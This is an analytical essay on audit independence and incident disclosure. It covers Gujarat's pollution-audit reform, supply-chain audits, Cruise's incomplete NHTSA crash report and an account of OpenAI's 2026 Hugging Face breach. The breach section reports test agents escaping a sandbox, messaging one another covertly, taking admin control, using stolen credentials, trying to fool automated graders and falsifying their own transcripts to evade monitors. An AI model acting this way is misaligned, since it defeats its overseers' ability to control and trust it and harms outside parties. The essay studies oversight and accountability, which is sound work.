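The new system also had no clear effect on whether plants submitted an audit. About 30% of plants in each group did not submit one in the first year, and the difference between the groups in the second year was small enough to be chance. Some were exempt or had closed, but Duflo and colleagues found signs that the dirtiest plants under the old system were avoiding audits.

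### Which parts of the package mattered

The experiment shows that the package worked, but not how much each part contributed, because every plant in the new system got all the parts. The researchers had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. For example, a plant that still chose its auditor could look for a lenient one even if the auditor was paid from a central pool.

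The evidence that pay for accuracy helped is weaker. The pollution auditors reported under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began, with no similar jump under the old system. But the researchers also reassigned auditors at that point, which might also have affected the reports.

Higher pay alone would probably have achieved little. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an auditor who had been taking no measurements would have to spend an extra 26,000 rupees per plant to audit properly. The new fee was only 21,000 rupees above the usual price, so a dishonest auditor could earn more by taking the higher fee and still inventing the readings.

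Even the bonuses did not fully close this gap, since the most accurate auditors earned only 17,500 rupees more than the least accurate. Some auditors may already have been taking some of the samples, which would reduce the added cost of reporting honestly. Otherwise, they must have feared losing future work or their certification if the colleges exposed them. Re-measurement therefore seems essential, though the experiment did not test the package without it.

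### What Gujarat kept

The board's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and re-measurement in 2012, but they needed the High Court's permission and did not start until January 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither the plants nor the board's officials can choose them. The plants still pay for the audits, but at a fixed price. 3ie reports that the board had still not introduced on-site re-measurement by 2019. Its officials instead checked the auditors' paperwork, which cannot expose plausible made-up figures. A former official said the board had adopted only the suggestions that were practicable.

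It is unclear how accurate the audits have been since. India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), examined audit reports on 26 industrial units for 2017 to 2019. It reported in *Other important issues* that the audit reports' air pollution data did not match the board's inspections or the plants' automatic monitors. The CAG did not say which figures were higher, and emissions vary from day to day, so the mismatch does not prove that auditors were still protecting plants. The audit reports were not public, so residents could not compare the figures themselves.

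Other states studied the reform but did not copy it, partly because they had no system of outside audits to improve. In August 2025 the national government introduced such a system. The rules from India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) require random assignment, but they also include audits commissioned by a project's owner among an auditor's duties. They leave fees to later guidelines and, as Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out, do not address the conflict of interest that payment can create.

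The government has since put the National Productivity Council in charge of certifying and monitoring the auditors, according to Deccan Chronicle's *National Productivity Council To Act As Designated Agency For Environment Audit*. The council is an autonomous body under the commerce ministry, so it may have the same kind of conflict of interest as Japan's former nuclear regulator.

### Audits of supply chains

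Clothing brands and other companies also hire auditors to check whether their suppliers' factories follow codes of conduct. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2021) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers around the world. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit. They also reported fewer when the audit team had visited the supplier before, had less training or experience, or was all male.

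These are correlations, and each could have more than one cause. A factory may have fewer violations on a second visit because it fixed the problems found on the first, and suppliers that pay for their own audits may differ from those that don't. Still, the result on payment fits the Gujarat experiment and comes from a much wider range of places.

*Monitoring the Monitors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014) summarises an earlier version of the study, which found that auditors with more training in auditing reported more violations, but those with more formal education did not. The researchers also took their results as support for rotating auditors. Gujarat's old system already limited auditors to three consecutive years at a plant, which suggests that rotation is not enough, since an auditor who has to leave one client still wants the next one to hire them.

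### When auditors are scarce or need permission

Random assignment was fairly easy in Gujarat because dozens of firms could do the work and more of them volunteered than the researchers needed. The engineering colleges could re-measure the results because they audited a different class of plant and did not compete for the same clients. In a field with only a handful of experts, a random draw may keep picking the same few people, and whoever checks an audit may be a colleague or rival of the auditor.

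An auditor may also need months to understand a complicated organisation. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where this is costly, as in financial accounting, a regulator could assign auditors for more than a year at a time. They note that auditors have more reason to protect their reputations in a market with few firms, but that recent American experience shows this does not reliably keep them honest. Longer assignments would also create repeat relationships, which were associated with fewer reported violations in supply chains.

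Re-measurement is harder to apply to security audits than to pollution audits. A second team can sample the same chimney ten days later by the same method and expect a broadly similar reading. But if an auditor concludes that a company's security was adequate, a second expert may honestly disagree, so it would be unfair to cut the first auditor's pay for the difference. A regulator could still recheck the factual parts of the audit, such as whether the auditor examined a particular log and correctly reported its contents. That would catch made-up findings, which seem to have been the main problem in Gujarat, but not lenient judgements.

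The need for consent is probably the biggest obstacle. A plant in Gujarat that refused to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. Where an audit is voluntary, the organisation can turn away an auditor it dislikes or restrict what they examine, whoever pays. For example, some evaluators of AI models take no payment from developers but still need the developers' permission to see internal data. India's 2025 rules give auditors the authority to enter a site, take samples and obtain documents when the government assigns the audit, but not when the owner commissions it.

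## Cruise: a crash report that left out the worst part

Even a regulator with strong legal powers may depend on a company's own account of an incident. In the United States, companies that run self-driving cars must describe certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. In October 2023 Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), reported a crash without saying that its car had dragged a woman along the road.

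At about 9:29 pm on October 2, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in central San Francisco, throwing her in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and started to pull over while she was pinned underneath. The car dragged her about 20 feet, causing severe injuries. The Nissan's driver fled.

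### What Cruise knew by morning

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to establish what Cruise had told the authorities. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, and Cruise (2024) released the firm's report in January 2024. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) notes that both companies were the firm's clients and that the report does not cover GM's internal discussions. The firm also did not interview the regulators. The report's timeline is still good evidence, because it relies heavily on messages from the time and often embarrasses Cruise.

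| Time on October 3 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:53 am | Cruise posts a public statement, whose writers do not yet know about the dragging |
| 2:14 am | The full video from the car becomes available, but the system notifies nobody |
| 3:45 am | An engineer tells an emergency chat channel with 77 employees in it that the car moved after the impact |
| 6:00 am | More than 100 people join a crisis meeting that discusses the dragging |
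| 6:28 am | A link to the full video appears in the channel |
| 6:45 am | Senior leaders discuss the dragging and decide not to change the public statement |
| 10:30 am | Cruise meets NHTSA |
| 11:30 am | Cruise meets the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) |
| 12:30 pm | Cruise phones the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) |
| 1:40 pm | Cruise sends NHTSA the full video |
| 2:37 pm | Cruise files its first written report with NHTSA |
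| 3:30 pm | Cruise meets the city's transport, police and fire departments |

Early news stories blamed the Cruise car and did not mention the Nissan, and executives became preoccupied with correcting them. Overnight, communications staff drafted a statement for reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". They kept using it well into the afternoon, although senior team members knew by then that the car had moved again. They also showed reporters a 21-second video that ended before the dragging. CNBC, ABC News and others reported that the car had stopped.

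Quinn Emanuel called the line inaccurate. It was arguably true, since the car did stop briefly, but it would have misled almost anyone who read it. Staff did not delete it from their script until October 13, after a company lawyer objected.

On October 5 a Forbes reporter asked about a local politician's claim that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise did not respond, because it wanted to avoid another round of coverage. Its head of communications maintained that the company had "no obligation to share anything with the press".

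### What officials saw

Cruise's staff planned to play officials the full 45-second video and then answer questions. According to notes from their preparation for the NHTSA meeting, a company lawyer considered the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly". The staff prepared an answer in case NHTSA asked about it, but did not plan to bring it up themselves.

The video kept freezing or blacking out during the NHTSA meeting. At least two people recalled that the engineer showing it also paused it after the impact to take questions and never resumed it. Nobody told NHTSA what it had missed. Afterwards a Cruise lawyer told a colleague that the meeting had gone "as well as it could", but that the video had cut out before the car moved again.

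Cruise and the DMV, which issues permits for driverless cars, disagree about how much of the video Cruise showed at their meeting. The DMV says the footage ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees present said the engineer played the full video, though with glitches. A forensic check of his computer was inconclusive. Ten days later, when Cruise showed a longer video from six cameras, a DMV official reportedly asked for the nine-camera view instead. This suggests that the DMV had seen at least part of the full video at the first meeting, but it doesn't suggest that the DMV had seen the dragging. The DMV says it learned about the dragging from another government agency.

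The CPUC, which regulates robotaxis as a passenger service, got only a phone call that day. In a sworn statement filed by the CPUC (2023), its analyst said a Cruise employee had described the car as stopping immediately and had not offered any video. The employee says he did offer it, and Cruise's internal messages from before the dispute support him. On October 19 Cruise sent the CPUC the video, with written answers that mentioned the attempt to pull over but not the woman under the car.

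The video played properly only for the city's transport, police and fire officials. They watched it several times and asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath, and Cruise's staff said yes. The video could therefore reveal the dragging if officials saw all of it and paid attention.

### Why the video was not enough

Cruise's main defence was that it had shown, or tried to show, regulators everything. But NHTSA also required Cruise to file a written report within a day, and the agency asked on the form for "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details".

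A paralegal who said he did not know about the dragging drafted this report. He sent it for approval to a communications director and two lawyers, both of whom knew that the car had moved again. The team changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian" and removed a line saying the car was undamaged, but nobody discussed mentioning the dragging.

Some employees believed that the form covered only the collision. One of the lawyers later drafted an explanation for staff, saying that the report's purpose was to notify NHTSA of a crash and that NHTSA had already seen the video. In the *Consent Order*, its 2024 settlement with Cruise, NHTSA acknowledged that it had received the video before the report but maintained that the report still broke the rules.

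NHTSA relies on these written reports to pick out crashes that need investigation. It also intends to publish most of what they contain, and a video in its files does not correct a public report.

Cruise had to update its report after ten days. The paralegal asked colleagues if they had any news about the incident or the pedestrian. One said no, meaning only that he had no news of her condition, and the paralegal told NHTSA that there were no updates. Cruise described the dragging to NHTSA in a recall report on November 2, and added it to the crash report the next day at GM's urging.

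Every sentence in the first report may have been true, but the report left out what the car did next. In a conversation, Cruise could say that nobody had asked about that, whereas NHTSA's form included the question. Federal prosecutors said the omission made the report "inaccurate and incomplete", and charged Cruise with providing a false record. The wording of the questions will matter just as much under state laws that require AI developers to report incidents.

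It is harder to say whether Cruise meant to deceive anyone. Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish that it did, and argued that a company hiding the dragging would be unlikely to have sent NHTSA the video the same day. But one employee recalled a colleague saying after the DMV meeting that they were "kind of lucky they didn't ask". In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge that included intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California).

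An admission in a settlement is weaker evidence than a verdict after a trial, but it undercuts the law firm's conclusion. I think the messages fit a collective reluctance to volunteer bad news better than a plan to hide it. Either way, NHTSA and the DMV would have left their meetings uninformed.

### Penalties and the end of the robotaxis

| Date | Consequence | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| October 24, 2023 | The DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits | – |
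| November 2023 | Cruise, having paused driverless service nationwide, recalls 950 driving systems | – |
| By June 2024 | Cruise settles with the injured woman | $8 million |
| June 2024 | CPUC penalty | $112,500 |
| September 2024 | NHTSA penalty, with two years of extra oversight | $1.5 million |
| November 2024 | Criminal fine and three-year deferred prosecution agreement | $500,000 |
| December 2024 | GM announces that it will stop funding the robotaxi business | – |

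Cruise first offered the CPUC $75,000 but later paid the maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld information, Carrier Management (2024) reported. The CPUC rejected calls for an independent investigation, according to SFist (2024), so much of what the public knows comes from the law firm that Cruise and GM hired.

Under the deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors can revive the criminal charge if Cruise breaks the terms within three years. They gave Cruise credit for publishing the findings of its internal investigation and for sharing some legally privileged documents. Such credit gives companies some reason to put their failures in writing, which lawyers who advise on cyberattacks often try to avoid.

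The three government penalties totalled about $2.1 million and probably mattered much less to Cruise than losing its permits. The DMV gave two grounds for the suspension, the car's dangerous behaviour and Cruise's failure to disclose it, so it is impossible to say how much the omission alone harmed the company. GM attributed its later withdrawal to cost and growing competition. NHTSA eventually closed its investigation into how the cars behaved around pedestrians, noting that Cruise had ceased operations.

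### The federal reporting order

Cruise breached a duty set by Standing General Order 2021-01, which NHTSA issued in June 2021. The order applies to manufacturers and operators that NHTSA names. It covers automated driving systems, which can do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which can steer and control speed together but needs constant human supervision.

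A company must report a crash that meets the criteria if the system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash began until the crash ended. The time limit for reporting starts when the company receives notice of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the facts.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) relaxed several of the requirements:

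| Type of crash | Earlier rule | Since June 16, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | One day, with an update after ten days | Five days |
| An airbag deploys | Five days | Five days |
| A vehicle needs towing | Five days | Five days, for automated driving only |
| Other crashes with property damage, automated driving only | All such crashes, by the 15th of the next month | Same deadline, but only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, or the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved |

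Companies must still send an update if they learn something important about certain details, including the narrative, the written description of the crash. They no longer have to file a monthly report when they have nothing to report. NHTSA estimates that the paperwork will take companies 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319.

NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* gives three reasons for dropping the one-day deadline. Companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, NHTSA often did not follow up for several days, and most companies contact NHTSA directly after a noteworthy crash. The first two reasons are sensible, but direct contact does not ensure full disclosure. Cruise contacted NHTSA the morning after its crash and met its staff within hours, but did not tell them about the dragging.

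NHTSA can fine a company up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a cap of about $139 million for a related series of violations. At that rate, leaving one report incomplete for 31 days, as Cruise did, could cost up to about $864,000.

### Confidential narratives and late reports

NHTSA publishes data from the reports, but companies can ask it to keep confidential the software version, the narrative, and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for. NHTSA can refuse. In the data it published in 2025, the carmaker Tesla's confidentiality claims hid its narratives, while the robotaxi company Waymo left most of its narratives readable. Without the narrative, an outsider may learn that a crash injured a pedestrian but not what the car did. Cruise should have described the dragging in the narrative, and if a company left out something similar from a confidential narrative,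 only NHTSA could catch it.

NHTSA also has to receive the reports on time. In August 2025, it opened an inquiry into Tesla, which had submitted numerous reports several months or more after the crashes. Tesla had to report most of these crashes within one or five days of receiving notice of them. NHTSA (2025) said that many of the reports had arrived in a single batch and others one after another. Tesla blamed a data collection problem that it said it had fixed. According to Claims Journal (2025), the inquiry was to examine the cause of the delays and what Tesla had done to prevent more. NHTSA formally requested information that September.

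Tesla's explanation may be true, but it shows a weakness in the order. The deadline runs from when a company receives notice of a crash, so a company that collects data badly may get more time to report.

Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* describes speculation in early 2025 that the new US administration would repeal the order. NHTSA instead kept it in the relaxed form. Mondaq reported that before the amendment, when the order was due to expire in April 2026, NHTSA had announced plans to propose a permanent rule. In 2026 NHTSA was still relying on the order and sought approval to keep collecting reports for another three years, though the order itself expires in April 2028.

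## OpenAI and the Hugging Face breach: an outside investigation on the company's terms

Cruise had to describe its crash on a federal form, and the road-safety regulator could fine it for leaving out the dragging. OpenAI had more freedom when its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Apart from any duty under state law, it could choose what to tell the public, and it set the terms on which outsiders could investigate.

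The breach began during a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI ran the models as tens of thousands of agents, programs that work through a task on their own, in an environment it had tried to isolate from the internet. Some of the agents got out and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, apparently looking for something that would help them cheat on the test. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to Hugging Face, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to be related to such tests.

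### Warnings before the breach

Much of what outsiders know about the weeks before the breach comes from a technical report that OpenAI published on August 26:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12–13 | Agents in training start leaving messages for one another in shared internal software |
| Around May 26 | An internal team notices the messages and some unauthorised internet access |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to a hacking test, and they advise that it need not stop |
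| July 4–5 | The shared software fails, and staff find that agents have taken administrator-level control of it |
| July 7 | OpenAI restarts the tests |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces a breach by an unidentified AI agent |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer of Hugging Face, asks whether the breach affected its data |
| July 19 | A second series of break-ins, this time within OpenAI's own systems, sets off an alert |
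| July 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the Hugging Face breach and tells the company |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI's staff had noticed agents misbehaving at least three times before the breach but did not stop testing for good. After the failure in early July, they took the software offline, closed the weaknesses they knew about and told the supplier about the flaw. They restarted the tests two days later, and the agents found another way out.

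OpenAI wrote that the leaders in charge of incident response had not known about the messages between agents or understood their significance. Yet the staff who investigated the June 27 alert had identified the agents' improvised message board. Either they did not pass this on, or their superiors did not see why it mattered. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

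Somebody saw the incident but did not classify it as serious, so for weeks nobody had to decide whether to tell the public. Much of the harm in American hospitals is likewise seen but not classified as serious.

OpenAI discovered its role in the breach partly by chance. The alert on July 19 concerned its own systems, and the activity behind it had not contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials after the breach. Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI system during its own investigation. It might well have identified OpenAI without help, so OpenAI could not have counted on keeping its role secret.

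### How the public account changed

OpenAI went public within about a day of making the connection, while DuPont and TEPCO took years. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) accepted that its models were responsible and described its findings as preliminary. But it did not mention the messages in May, the alert in June or the failure in July, although some of its staff had known about each of them. The people who wrote the statement may not have known, or may not yet have seen the connection.

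The statement also did not mention that the agents had communicated with one another. It said that OpenAI's security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which is true of the alert on July 19. By then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for six days and Hugging Face had already announced it, but many readers would have taken the statement to mean that OpenAI had caught the attack.

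In an update on July 28, OpenAI added that its agents had used exposed credentials to get into accounts on four other services, and said that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. A month later, its technical report described how, on July 19, agents running a different internal model had regained administrator access to the shared software and then taken control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems. That model belonged to the same family as OpenAI's next product, Astra, though OpenAI stressed that it was a distinct model with different later training. The July update was accurate about Hugging Face, but it left out the July 19 incident, which would have interested anyone worried about the next release.

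OpenAI had already revealed some of this in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, before the technical report came out. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI said in the talk that agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and had continued to compromise the company's own systems after July 13. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt carried out an outside investigation for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They published their findings on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's report.

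OpenAI's report covers the earlier warnings, the company's response and the models' training, while the outside investigators' report covers how the agents behaved. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but took part anyway.

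The reports disagree about what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI said the agents were looking for solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents spent most of their effort learning how the automated scoring worked so they could fool it. The difference matters because a developer can deal with the first problem by hiding the answers, but the second involves agents trying to deceive their evaluators. Hugging Face's investigators also thought the agents were looking for solutions, but they had less evidence because they could see what the agents did in Hugging Face's systems but not the reasoning OpenAI had recorded.

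The reports also seem to conflict over whether agents succeeded in falsifying the records. OpenAI said none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. But the outside investigators found clear evidence of falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI gave them, or about 7%. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use logs other than these transcripts, or if OpenAI did not observe these cases. The investigators could not resolve the conflict before publication because they had not seen OpenAI's report and checking it was not part of their job.

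### The terms of the investigation

METR and Redwood reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29. They took no payment, in line with METR's usual policy, but accepted free use of an OpenAI model to analyse the data, which they valued at about $400,000. OpenAI set the period they could examine, from June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions:

- Which models took part, and had OpenAI intended them for release?
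- What instructions did the agents receive?
- What did the agents do, and in what order?
- How did they reason, and how did this change?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did the design of the test contribute?

The first six questions resemble ones that METR had proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh. The answer was yes, largely because the test included tasks that nobody could complete in the intended way. In OpenAI's own tests, no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

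The list omitted three of METR's earlier questions: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat.

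OpenAI's own report admitted that training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating and that this behaviour had become more common as training went on, so the company did not use these exclusions simply to hide bad news. But readers have to take its word for how serious the problem was, and for some more reassuring claims. For example, OpenAI said that a review system it offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the cases it checked. That claim is based on OpenAI's preliminary experiments, and the outside investigators' terms did not allow them to assess it.

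The limits on dates and questions combined to narrow the investigation. The period excluded the messages in May and the break-ins on July 19. It included the alert on June 27 and the failure in early July, but none of the seven questions asked how OpenAI's staff had responded. The investigators could describe how agents had gained control of the shared software on June 26, but not assess why staff let the test continue the next day. That decision is probably the most important one for judging the company's conduct, and no outsider has checked OpenAI's account of it under this agreement.

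Access to evidence was better, though it depended on OpenAI's cooperation. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems, but they could ask for data, and they spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They could not query the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told them its own researchers could not use it either. The company had stopped running the model on July 25, four days before the agreement, which was a sensible precaution but prevented the investigators from testing how the model behaved.

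The plan was for two days on site. According to Wijk and colleagues, they raised questions in their first report about how OpenAI had put the data together, and OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August. In their second report they said the data was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back again in mid-August and gave them far more. The investigators could not force OpenAI to hand over anything, but they could say publicly what was missing. That seems to have been enough here, perhaps because so many people were waiting for the report. A company would be under much less pressure after an incident nobody had heard of.

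### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI let the investigators describe the scope and general terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information. It also commented on drafts, and in response the investigators made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone.

To limit the damage from redactions, the report opens by stating that, except where noted, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". When OpenAI wanted to remove something, it and the investigators tried to agree on wording that would tell readers what kind of information was missing. If they had failed to agree about something important, the investigators would have disclosed that in the opening statement.

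This arrangement is clever because OpenAI could withhold information without hiding that it had done so. Readers can see, for example, that OpenAI removed some information about how it had trained and used the main model. It also allowed only 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, though the investigators' private report to the company had included over 100. The investigators had to paraphrase some of the others.

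The statement covers only information that mattered to the investigators' conclusions. Details of how OpenAI trained the main model might matter a great deal to someone who wants to know why it behaved as it did. But the agreement excluded that question, so the investigators could truthfully say that nothing else important was missing.

METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and it did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that these concerns influenced judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. An auditor in Gujarat who wanted to be hired again had a similar reason to be lenient with a factory. METR had no fee to lose, but it still needed OpenAI's permission to do this kind of work.

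### Tracing 100 messages

An investigator who receives data from the organisation under investigation has to ask what it left out. OpenAI at first provided about 285 transcripts, which recorded what individual agents did and how they reasoned. It chose them by searching for signs of steps in the intrusion. Such a search may miss agents that played a less obvious part, and the company decides which signs to look for.

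For the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, which overlapped with the first set. It had found them with a simpler search, for agents that had used the main message board in the days of the incident. This brought the investigators' total to about 1,300.

The investigators also had a copy of the message board, which they used to check the transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random from July 7 to 13 and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. If OpenAI had left out many agents, many messages would have had no matching action. From the results, Wijk and colleagues estimated that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. However, most transcripts were missing small pieces and some seemed to end early, so the investigators thought they had records of only a little over 90% of the activity.

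A sample of 100 is large enough for this purpose. Suppose that agents missing from the data had written a share m of all the messages. The chance that every message in the sample would still have a match is

(1 − m)¹⁰⁰

If m were 3%, this would be about 5%. So if the investigators had matched all 100 messages, they could have been fairly confident that missing agents wrote less than 3% of the total.

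The test is much worse at finding a small but important gap. The board contained about 63,000 messages, not counting files. If 20 crucial messages had come from agents that OpenAI left out, the sample would have had only about a 3% chance of including any of them.

The test also could not show whether the copy of the message board was complete, because OpenAI had supplied the copy. The full copy had about 20 million entries. The investigators worked with the 1.2 million that began with the two letters agents used to mark their messages. They looked at the rest with the help of an OpenAI researcher and found no sign of deliberate messages. Agents had also communicated in ways the copy did not capture. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication through the shared software. The investigators thought this estimate was plausible but did not examine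 it carefully.

The test could not have detected an agent that took part in the attack without posting on the board. Because the sample began on July 7, the test also provided no evidence about whether OpenAI's records from May or June were complete.

Records that OpenAI did not control would provide a stronger check, as GE's copies did in Japan. Hugging Face's technical reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13, according to IBTimes UK. Comparing those actions with the transcripts could reveal agents missing from OpenAI's data, but only if those agents left traces at Hugging Face.

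Besides the missing data, investigators had to deal with agents that had tried to falsify their own transcripts, some successfully. All the falsified entries that the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. This is a new problem for incident investigation. At TEPCO, for example, only people could alter an inspection report to hide a crack.

There was also far too much material for three people to read in six days, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach, for much of the analysis. They found that it made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed. They were therefore less confident in their findings than they would have been in a simpler case.

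### Criticism of the investigation

Greg Casar, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, objected that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access is not public release". House members had asked OpenAI to hand over its internal incident logs by August 24, but the company provided only some of them, a week late, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026).

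Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs the Senate's subcommittee on disaster management, made more specific complaints in a letter to OpenAI on September 9. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that Hawley criticised the investigators' lack of access to the main model and said OpenAI had "redacted many important details" about it. This is compatible with the investigators' statement that any important redaction was noted in the text, because Hawley was objecting to redactions that were noted there.

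Hawley also wrote that OpenAI had known its agents were "exhibiting rogue behavior" and had let the tests continue. MeriTalk points out that the outside investigators did not establish when OpenAI became aware of this. OpenAI's report supports much of the accusation, since it describes the alert on June 27 and the decision not to stop the tests. The report doesn't show that senior leaders understood the danger, and OpenAI says they did not. A public investigator with the power to demand internal messages and question staff, as some proposals envisage, could test that claim.

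In a brief reply to the senators, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). The report contains embarrassing facts that OpenAI could have left out, such as the decision on June 27. The reply is therefore a fair answer to anyone who thinks OpenAI disclosed nothing, but it does not address the complaint that OpenAI decided which of its claims outsiders could check.

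Wijk and colleagues defended the exercise as an excellent precedent. They praised OpenAI for inviting outsiders in while its own investigation was still under way, and for sharing over a thousand unredacted transcripts. The praise is fair, because outsiders rarely see such evidence so soon. GSK released its patient forms only after negotiations, more than a decade after Study 329 appeared. But the precedent could also lower expectations, because another developer could offer similar terms, with the same questions excluded, and say that it had met the standard.

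METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate hearing on September 30 that the government and AI companies should give the public more information about models' abilities, safeguards and incidents. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that he cited the Hugging Face breach as a case where more openness could help others learn.

### The dismissal of three safety staff

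Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, had helped investigate the breach. Korbak said he had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, and that OpenAI had told him verbally it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his objection that "talking to METR was my job".

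OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising safety concerns. It said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Balesni denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Neither side has published evidence that settles the matter. OpenAI may have had good grounds for firing them, since a company can want its staff to help outside investigators but still forbid sharing certain secrets.

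Even so, the dismissals could make the next investigation harder. METR and Redwood relied on conversations with OpenAI's researchers to understand the incident and the data. Staff who believe a colleague lost his job over such conversations may say less, whatever the real reason was. The three warned in a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership that their former colleagues were already afraid. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations and remained committed to bringing in outside evaluators.

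Pilots who write to NASA have some protection against this kind of fear because their reports are confidential. OpenAI's researchers spoke to investigators on their employer's premises, under an agreement their employer had made with the investigators.

### The Senate inquiry and California's lawsuit

Hawley opened a formal inquiry into the breach with a letter. He asked 16 questions and requested answers and documents by October 1, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. The questions went well beyond the terms of the outside investigation. Hawley asked why OpenAI had continued testing, and he wanted a list of every incident since the company's founding in which its agents had compromised test environments or outside systems.

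The inquiry has so far made little new information public, and neither the subcommittee nor OpenAI appears to have published any answers. The September 30 hearing, held a day before the deadline, ended without agreement on what to do next. Senators from both parties wanted more accountability, but Hawley was mainly interested in liability. Around the time of the hearing, he outlined a bill that would make AI companies liable for harm caused by agents they had designed recklessly. It would also let prosecutors charge companies that knew their agents could commit crimes but failed to create reasonable safeguards. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reported that it was unclear when Hawley would introduce the bill.

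Liability would give developers a stronger reason to prevent breaches, but it could make them less willing to describe the ones that happen. Fear of lawsuits already has this effect after cyberattacks. OpenAI admitted in its technical report that earlier signals could have prompted a response, and a plaintiff would want a document like that.

The inquiry may also lose its leader, because Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, will chair the full committee in the new Congress and Hawley will presumably have to give up the subcommittee. Hassan has promised that one of the committee's first hearings will cover AI's risks to national security and infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). It isn't clear whether that hearing will return to the questions in Hawley's letter.

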